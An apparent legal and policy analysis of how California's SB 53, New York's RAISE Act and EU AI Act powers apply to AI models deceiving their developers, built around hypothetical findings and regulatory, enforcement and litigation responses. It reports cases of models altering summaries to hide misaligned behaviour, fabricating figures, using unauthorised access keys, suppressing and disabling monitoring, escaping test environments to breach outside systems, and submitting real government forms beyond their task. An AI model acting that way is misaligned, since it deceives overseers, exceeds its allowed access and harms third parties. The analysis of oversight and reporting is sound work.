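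The weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. It has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, an employee who flags a case has no assurance that the public will hear of it. Missing the six-day target would not in itself violate SB 53, because the target is not part of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI designated as its framework under that law. The framework does refer to voluntary commitments when it describes how staff decide whom to contact after an incident, but that is a weak basis for an enforcement case.

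### The first six cases

ITPro describes all six cases. None appears to have clearly required an incident report, but the first two are close to conduct that SB 53 covers.

| What the model did | Closest legal category | Main obstacle to a duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model changed the summaries it used to continue its work, in order to disregard its normal constraints | Deception of the developer (California) | It is unclear whether the changes misled OpenAI's monitoring |
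| GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour | Deception of the developer (California) | The behaviour was reportedly hidden from users |
| A model used access keys without authorisation while looking for earnings figures, then fabricated the figures | Cybersecurity breach (EU Code) | No serious consequence is known |
| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | None | It misled a user and caused no known harm |
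| Models used a software repository as a message board | Cybersecurity breach (EU Code) | Posting messages is not necessarily an attack |
| Agents shared files on a public hosting site, although their task required local files only | Infringement of data-protection obligations (EU) | It would matter mainly if the files held personal data |

OpenAI found 27 instances of the summary editing in the first case. Repetition makes an innocent error less likely, but the legal question is what the model could have done if nobody had noticed. If OpenAI's monitoring also relied on the summaries, and the model had access to important systems, the case would resemble the more serious version of Finding C. But if researchers could see the full record, the edits may not have deceived OpenAI.

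Without a legal deadline, a case can also go unpublished for months. The Indian Express dates one file upload to October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it, and the agents' file sharing to April 2026. OpenAI says it observed all six cases in the previous six months, so it may have discovered the October upload long after it happened. OpenAI also warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs.

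### Reports to the federal government

Companies also told federal officials about incidents that none of the three laws clearly covered. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised.

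SB 53 probably did not require that report, because nobody was hurt and submitting the wrong form does not deceive the developer. Even so, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers they must disclose incidents immediately, although Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to support this demand. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. OpenAI had said in September that it was working on its own proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the government.

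In a similar case in late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and with Census Bureau data. OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). That classification matters under the EU Code, which sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but California's definition of a deception incident does not use the word "breach".

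These disclosures are a small part of what the companies have found. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and none were known to have caused tangible harm. Many probably came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, which California and New York exclude from their reporting requirements. But a model that bypasses a monitor in ordinary use may be Finding C, so someone has to separate those cases from the rest.

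The number also complicates proposals for wider reporting. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and GovAI wants the law to cover near misses and internal use. If developers sent OES 20,000 such cases in a year, it would receive about 80 every working day. A rule that covered only deception outside tests would produce fewer reports, but OES would still depend on developers to identify the cases.

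## What the EU AI Office can require

The AI Office can act without waiting for a developer to report a finding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and ask a provider to add safeguards or take a model off the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages give the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

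| Power | Condition | Possible use after Finding C (deception of monitoring in ordinary internal use) |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | For anything beyond the documentation the Act requires, the information must be necessary to assess compliance | Ask for the logs and the company's risk assessment |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Existing information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating systemic risk at EU level | Test whether the model evades monitoring |
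| Request compliance (Article 93(1)(a)) | Necessary and appropriate, and only for duties under Articles 53 and 54 | Ask the company to correct its technical documentation |
| Request risk mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Ask the company to stop the model changing security software |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | Necessary and appropriate | Ask the company to stop selling the model in the EU |

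The Act makes only two of these powers depend on an earlier step. The Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has is insufficient, and the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation. The Commission will probably still use the powers as a series of escalating steps, as Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, describes them.

### Requests for information

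The Commission needs no evidence of wrongdoing to send a request under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and the deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer can answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for the answer.

A request from the Office can require a company to disclose a finding that it had no duty to report. Suppose the Office asks on 1 March 2027, "Has your model deceived your monitoring since its release?" The company would have to include Finding C for its answer to be complete, even if the model was only editing a sales dashboard. It could leave out Finding A (an internal signal of concealment), because nobody has seen the model deceive anyone. If the Office asked for "any evidence that the model conceals information", the company would have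 to include the signal and explain its doubts about that evidence.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office headed those requests "Simple request for information". That heading could mislead a company into thinking a reply is optional. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems that the Office supervises. But model providers must comply with requests under Article 91, and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

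### The Commission's own evaluation

Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission can request the model's weights, source code and access to its hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running, and to get every level of access that the provider's employees have.

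That is enough access to investigate Finding A. Officials could rerun the session that produced the signal, apply their own probe to the activations and look for the same pattern elsewhere. They would face the same technical limits as the company, including false alarms.

The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would record the officials' tests. The regulation's stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Turning off logging also helps when testing a deceptive model, because the provider cannot train the model to pass the tests without seeing them.

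The Commission can have independent experts do the work. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts with such contracts can still be chosen, but the rule could make the choice difficult because specialist testing firms often work for developers. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

Access may be harder to get in practice than the regulation suggests. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October 2026 AFP report in The New Indian Express, says the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders. An EU official acknowledged that this could happen again. American law might then prevent a provider from meeting a European demand for access.

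### Could deception alone justify a withdrawal?

A model's deception of its developer would probably not be enough on its own for the Commission to act, because the AI Act does not prohibit it. The Commission would have to connect the deception to a risk or to a breach by the provider.

Before the Commission can require mitigation measures, the AI Act explicitly requires an evaluation of the model that raises serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to show that harm has occurred or is certain, but it must show more than the model's ability to deceive, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Commission counts loss of control as such a risk, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

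Restriction, withdrawal and recall are more severe, yet Article 93 attaches no such condition to them and requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could request a withdrawal without evaluating the model or finding a systemic risk. There is a reasonable case for this reading, because the legislature put the condition in one point and left it out of the next, and because the power also covers general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk.

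On the other reading, the Commission must meet at least the same standard to request a withdrawal as to request mitigation. It would be odd if officials had to test a model before asking for an extra safeguard but could ask for the model's withdrawal on suspicion. The word "necessary" also implies that a milder measure would not be enough, and EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

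The literal reading is probably right about the formal requirement, since a court would hesitate to add a condition that the legislature omitted. But this would make less difference than it seems, because if the Commission based a withdrawal on systemic risk, it would still have to prove that removing the model was necessary, which would be hard without an evaluation.

The findings would fare differently:

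- **Finding A** could prompt a request for information and perhaps an evaluation, but it could not support a withdrawal. If officials reproduced the signal and still saw no misconduct, they might be seriously concerned, but they would have little to substantiate the concern.
- **Finding C** could support mitigation if an evaluation showed that the model evades monitoring across many tasks and can do serious damage when it does. A single false report about a sales dashboard would not be enough.
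- **Finding D** (the same deception, with damage to a third party) is the strongest case, because the model has already caused harm outside the company. Damage of $5 million to one business is not a systemic risk in itself. The Commission would have to show that the same thing could happen to many of the businesses that use the model.

Finding B (deception in a test) would also count under Article 93, which has no exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. Officials could repeat the test themselves.

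Withdrawing the model from customers would also be a poor remedy for Finding C, because the deception happened during internal use and the company's own engineers could keep using the model. A mitigation measure could address that internal use directly. Withdrawal would make more sense if customers gave the model similar access and relied on the same monitoring.

For Finding D, the Commission would first have to consider whether a restriction would work. If the model caused damage through unrestricted network access, the company could remove that feature for EU customers and keep selling the model without it. A signatory of the Code of Practice might already have done this under its own commitments, which would make a request from the Commission harder to justify.

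### Urgent measures

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation points to one.

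The Commission can take this route without an evaluation, but only if it suspects the provider of a breach. If the company knew about Finding D, left the model's network access unchanged and told nobody, the Commission could point to possible failures to mitigate the risk and report the incident. The same deception would be much weaker grounds for an order if the company had cut off the access and reported on time.

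A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order a product kept off the market before a hearing. Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that could end in a fine, and such an order is arguably more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request the same result, but that request would follow a hearing and would not be an order.

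### Negotiation, hearings and the courts

The Office can, but need not, start a structured dialogue before it requests information, access or measures. Before an evaluation, the dialogue can cover the provider's internal testing and safeguards, so a company might have to decide then how much to say about Finding B.

If the Commission is considering measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during the dialogue. The company in the example might offer to remove the model's access to monitoring software and pay for quarterly outside tests. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company avoids a contested finding about its model, and the Commission gets safeguards without having to prove systemic risk.

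The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision to close them relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks change significantly. For example, it could reopen a case about Finding C that a company had settled without mentioning 40 similar false reports.

Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure. Before taking the measure, it must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

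A provider can ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, such as one demanding access to its model. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Providers can probably challenge measures under Article 93 too, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission might argue that there is no decision to annul, since the Act describes these measures as requests.

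### If the provider has never released the model

The Commission says its powers extend to models still in testing. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

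Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market.

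Regnier's test, whether a model has affected the market, is hard to find in the Act's text. The Act's scope depends mainly on whether a model is on the market, and it excludes models used only for research and development before release. His position is easier to defend if the company already uses the model for ordinary work, though the dispute over internal use would remain.

The answer may also depend on which power the Commission uses. If the provider already sells another model, the Commission can request information about the unreleased one when that information bears on the first model's risks, for example because both models deceived the same monitoring system. A demand to test the unreleased model is easier to resist, because the provider can argue that the Act doesn't cover that model.

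The Commission cannot withdraw or recall a model that has not been supplied to anyone; at most, it could try to prevent the release. If the Act applies at all, the Commission could also require mitigation measures that restrict how the company uses the model internally, because such measures do not depend on market supply. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab suggested to Soares that regulators could consider restricting internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. He also pointed out that a provider facing restrictions can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one.

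Under Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), a provider that relied on the research exclusion must still comply with the Act once it places the model on the market.

### How the Office can learn of a finding without a report

One of the main tasks of the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, is to alert the Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and can include information the experts gathered themselves.

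"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the one for mitigation measures, so an alert could rest on evidence that would not justify any restriction. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 experts. The Commission can then use any of its investigative powers after informing the Board, but it does not have to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, if the panel shows that the information is needed.

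The panel is more likely to find deception that outsiders can reproduce than a signal in a company's private records, so an employee is a more likely source for Finding A. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes the Office's whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. Article 87 separately extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

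Anonymity may offer less protection when few people know about a finding. If only three researchers have seen the concealment signal, the company could infer from a detailed request by the Office that one of them reported it. The Office has promised confidentiality, but it cannot ask useful questions about the signal without revealing that it knows something.

Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model can complain under Article 89(2). Suppose a bank uses the model to process loan applications and notices that the model falsifies its activity logs. The bank would have to explain how the provider infringed Articles 53 to 55, for example by failing to assess this risk, because the falsification is not itself an infringement. The bank must also identify itself and sign the complaint. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the bank can give its views before the Commission closes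 them.

A member of the public who noticed the same behaviour could not report it through the Office's general complaints tool, which excludes model providers' obligations under those articles. They could still publish what they had seen. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen acknowledged in November that it had learned of some incidents from the press.

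### Fines

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with turnover above €500 million, so a provider with turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

Some reports give higher figures. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that maximum does not apply to breaches of the model rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently:

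- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

All four grounds for a fine concern the provider's conduct, so the Commission cannot fine a company merely because its model behaved deceptively. After Finding D, it could fine the company for negligently failing to report the incident. After Finding A, the company more realistically risks a fine for giving a misleading answer to the Office's questions.

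Breaking a binding commitment is not listed as a ground for a fine. The Commission could reopen the case and look for an underlying infringement, but it is less clear that it could fine the provider for the broken commitment alone. When it sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take account of commitments the provider made to it or under a code of practice.

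Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file under strict terms.

The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, starting from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. If the company appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

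### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because he has represented model providers in their dealings with the Office.

One set of requests concerned security, independent outside testing and post-release monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

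In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would make an evaluation under Article 92 more practical. The Office had about 125 staff in October, AFP reported, and Benifei and Pandit thought it needed more people and technical expertise.

Press coverage then probably overstated how far the Commission's inquiries had progressed. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeated this. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that, according to Euronews, the Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But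 the Virkkunen remarks quoted by Bot Mutiny mention only security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests.

In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said all the companies had answered the August requests and the Office was analysing their replies. On Friday 6 November, the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission a complete picture, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

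She also said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later, which suggests it had not yet opened one. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine against any model provider. Its testing of Mythos does not show that it has begun a formal evaluation, because a provider can give officials access voluntarily.

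## What American regulators can require

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets state officials test a model or take it off the market, as the European Commission can. The two acts require large developers to give California and New York information about dangerous models, and let the states penalize developers that withhold it or mislead them. To change how a company tests or uses a model, a state has to rely on older, more general laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

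### After a report in California

OES reviews each incident report, may share it within government, and must produce anonymized annual figures starting in January 2027. So few companies train frontier models that anonymizing the figures may not hide which company had an incident. If OES counted one incident involving internal use, and the press had covered only one such incident, readers would guess which company it was.

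SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand logs, question staff or inspect a model. Suppose the company in the example reports the more serious version of Finding C, in which a model in ordinary internal use deceived monitoring while changing software that supervises other models. OES can ask for the transcript, but the act does not require the company to hand it over. If officials doubt the company's account, their best option is to involve the Attorney General.

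Nobody can use SB 53 to order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, however alarming the report. The company could keep the model running without breaching the act, unless it had committed to do otherwise in its own safety framework.

### California's penalties

Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

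- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 does not penalize a company for having a deceptive model, so a company that reports Finding C on time and follows its framework owes no penalty under it.

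The act does not define what counts as a single violation. If a framework requires a review after every test in which a model lies, and the company skips ten reviews, the state could claim ten violations and the company could argue that it committed one continuing violation. The difference in penalties is up to $9 million.

### New York's new office

The RAISE Act gives DFS more room to act. DFS's new office must monitor compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Through rules implementing the act, DFS could also settle questions that California has left open, such as whether deceiving an outside testing firm counts as deceiving the developer's monitoring, or what a quarterly summary must contain. A rule could not require an incident report for Finding B (deception in a test built to elicit it), because the statute excludes such tests.

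The office's investigative powers are less clear. The law firm describes DFS's enforcement authority as broad but mentions no specific power to subpoena records or test models. DFS might try to adopt a rule requiring developers to keep certain logs and produce them on request. A developer could object that such a rule goes beyond implementing the act, although it would be hard for DFS to monitor compliance without seeing any records.

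New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with DFS before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety, and the law firm does not describe any power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. DFS can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford. Large developers also pay a share of the office's operating costs.

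The main penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The $1 million figure is a maximum, although Davis Wright Tremaine writes of fines "starting at" that amount. A developer may have to deal with both DFS, which writes the rules and reads the reports, and the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act and can take the developer to court.

Suppose the company fails to report the serious version of Finding C and then tells California and New York in its next summary that its monitoring has worked without exception. If these count as two violations, the company could face penalties of up to $2 million in California. In New York, the maximum would be $4 million if the misleading summary counts as a subsequent violation, or $2 million if "subsequent" means after the state has already penalised the company once. By comparison, the EU could fine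 a company with turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

California has powers under general law that SB 53 does not give it. In September 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena was meant to compel OpenAI to give more detail about the security of its models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

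The California Attorney General's office says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted during the investigation to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

SB 53 would not necessarily have required companies to report any of those cases to the state, because a loss of control that injures nobody is usually not reportable. A subpoena can apply whether or not anyone was injured, so a company may have to tell the Attorney General about a finding it could lawfully have kept from OES.

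The state still considered OpenAI's answers inadequate. It says the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 incidents are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

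### The lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
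- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Much of the case concerns what OpenAI knew. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

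The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The complaint's title lists abatement (removing the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, although KPBS describes the money as damages.

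The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted a violation for every user who received a misleading statement, the total could be many millions of dollars. The court's order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to keep dangerous models offline during tests or to tell the state about every loss of control. SB 53 requires neither.

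OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

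The first point could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, since common industry practice is some evidence of what is reasonable. It would not help much against the claim about misleading statements, because a company can still misdescribe a problem that other companies share. OpenAI could also argue that testing models with their safeguards removed is how developers find out what the models can do. The state's best answer is that it objects only to doing this without adequate containment.

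As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either claim, and there seems to be no press coverage of any later filing.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officers act against a nuisance. The introduction accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and obstructing the investigation, but does not mention SB 53 or a missing incident report. IBTimes UK's summary of the two claims does not mention SB 53 either.

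The state could still allege a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law without naming the act in the caption, because that law treats a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. The accusation about internal policies could support such an allegation if those policies were part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53. KPBS also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, which might be relevant to the act's whistleblower rules.

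Still, the state probably did not build its case on SB 53. California had already said that the breach fell below the act's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in September, and alleging that OpenAI should have reported the breach to OES would have contradicted that position. The state could make a claim about unsafe testing and misleading statements whether or not a report was due.

A future case could use both laws. Suppose the company in the example promised in its framework to suspend any model that deceives its monitoring, then left the model in Finding C running. Breaking that promise violates SB 53, which provides only a penalty. But the violation is arguably also an unlawful business practice, which a court can order the company to stop. A judge would then have grounds to suspend the model, based on the company's own framework.

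The same reasoning could apply to smaller developers, which SB 53 requires to report but does not penalise. A small developer could reasonably object, since the legislature seems to have deliberately exempted it from penalties. An order to file the overdue report would be easier to justify than a fine.

### What this means for the four findings

The lawsuit shows how an internal finding can become evidence against a company that had no duty to report it. California relies on OpenAI's knowledge that its models could behave deceptively and destructively. If the company in the example recorded Finding B in February and the model damaged a hospital's computers in April, the state could cite the February test to show that the damage was foreseeable.

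This gives companies some reason not to look for deception, which would be an unfortunate result of a safety case. But the state also blames OpenAI for failing to notice what its agents were doing, so not looking carries some risk too.

Finding A (an internal signal of concealment) would rarely support a claim by itself, but it could matter if the company told customers it had looked inside the model and found nothing suspicious. Finding D (the same deception as in Finding C, with damage to a third party) most closely resembles California's case against OpenAI, because the model entered and harmed someone else's systems.

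Part of the complaint also resembles Finding C. According to the Associated Press story that Broadband Breakfast published, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this in ordinary use to hide their actions, OpenAI had to consider whether the episode was a critical safety incident. If OpenAI learned only that the agents could do it, it had found a weakness in its monitoring, which belongs in its internal risk assessment rather than in an incident report. The published account does not make clear which happened.

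### Other claims under general law

Others besides California's Attorney General can use the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite incidents including an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police and an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government healthcare database.

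Private plaintiffs, unlike the state, must show that the practice cost them money or property, which may be difficult for a group whose own systems no agent has touched. They also cannot collect the law's civil penalties. But if they can show such a loss, they may obtain internal documents from all five companies before trial, which could reveal findings that never reached a regulator.

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business's repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A company that regularly broke the RAISE Act could therefore face a court order as well as penalties, though one missed report probably would not be enough.

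The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers by the autumn, as Duball notes. The commission enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could challenge a misleading statement about a model even if Congress displaced the state AI laws. It can act on a finding that does not meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident.

### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

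On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Chen quotes two parts of the proposal. The first would require companies to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could expose a third party's confidential information. The second would require stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security controls.

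The proposal fits the Hugging Face breach closely, but it would do little to get the findings in the running example reported. The company discovered Findings C and D in ordinary internal use, not in training or evaluation, so a literal reading of the monitoring duty excludes both. Had the conduct in Finding D occurred during a test, it would have qualified only if it could have exposed the victim's confidential information. Wiping a company's servers without being able to read them might not qualify.

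The second part is more relevant to Finding C. If a model deceived the monitoring system to bypass a security check, that might show that the company's protections were too weak. The company would then have to improve them, but the published wording does not require it to tell OES what happened. OpenAI asks for monitoring and protection but does not expressly ask California to widen the definition of a reportable incident. Without that change, a developer could detect another breach like July's and still have no clear duty to report it.

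OpenAI's motives have also drawn criticism. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, an expert interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) said the request for more regulation could help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said large companies may be able to absorb the cost of such safeguards when their rivals cannot. OpenAI says its new controls have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

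This objection depends on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, they would burden OpenAI's largest competitors but not a start-up. The published wording does not specify which developers the duties would cover. The proposal could also benefit OpenAI and still be a good rule.

Press accounts give different dates for OpenAI's earlier opposition to SB 53. Chen says the company opposed the bill in 2024, while Quiroz-Gutierrez says it lobbied against it in 2025. The later date must be right, because SB 53 did not exist in 2024. Chen may be thinking of SB 1047, an earlier, stricter AI bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

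Wiener considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the July hack, but he does not appear to have publicly endorsed OpenAI's wording. His criticism implies a need to change what developers must report, and OpenAI's text does not include such a change.

### Other proposals and their prospects

Several other proposals would change who must report or what they must report. The table shows their likely effect on the four findings.

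| Proposal | What it would newly cover |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 | None of the four findings for reporting. It would require monitoring for some conduct like Finding D, but only in training or evaluation |
| Newsom's November recommendations | Possibly Findings C and D, depending on how far the state widened incident reporting |
| GovAI's recommendation to lawmakers | Probably Finding B and milder versions of Finding C, because it would extend reporting to evaluations, internal use and near misses |
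| New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill | No new kind of finding, but more developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | None under state law. It would stop states from adding new duties to report incidents |

None of them would clearly make Finding A reportable. A rule that did would need to specify how strong an internal signal must be to trigger a report, or regulators would receive many of the false alarms that probes produce.

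SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which matters most for deception.

No amendment like the one OpenAI proposed appears to have passed by early December 2026. OpenAI published its request ten days before the Legislature's deadline for passing most bills that year. Ordinary bills passed in 2027 generally take effect on 1 January 2028, although an urgent bill with two-thirds support can take effect immediately. The company in the example should therefore expect to apply the current text on 1 February 2027.

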